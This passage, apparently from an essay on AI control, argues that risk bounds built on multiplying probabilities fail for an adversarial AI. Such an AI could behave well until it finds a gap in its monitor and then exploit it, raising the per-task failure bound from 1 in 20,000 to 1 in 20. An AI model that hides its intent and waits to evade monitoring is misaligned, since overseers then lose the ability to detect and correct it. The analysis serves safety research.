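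The calculation also fails if the AI is trying to get past the monitor. Unlike a reactor, such an AI could behave well until it found a gap in the monitor and then use it. Whether the AI fails would then depend on whether the monitor is imperfect, so the probabilities can't be multiplied, and the bound rises to *p*ᵦ from the first task on. Evidence that the AI is not an adversary, which the questioner hoped to gather during training, is therefore valuable even to someone who has a proof. With *p*ᵦ at 0.05, the bound on a single task is 1 in 20,000 if the AI is not an adversary and 1 in 20 if it is.
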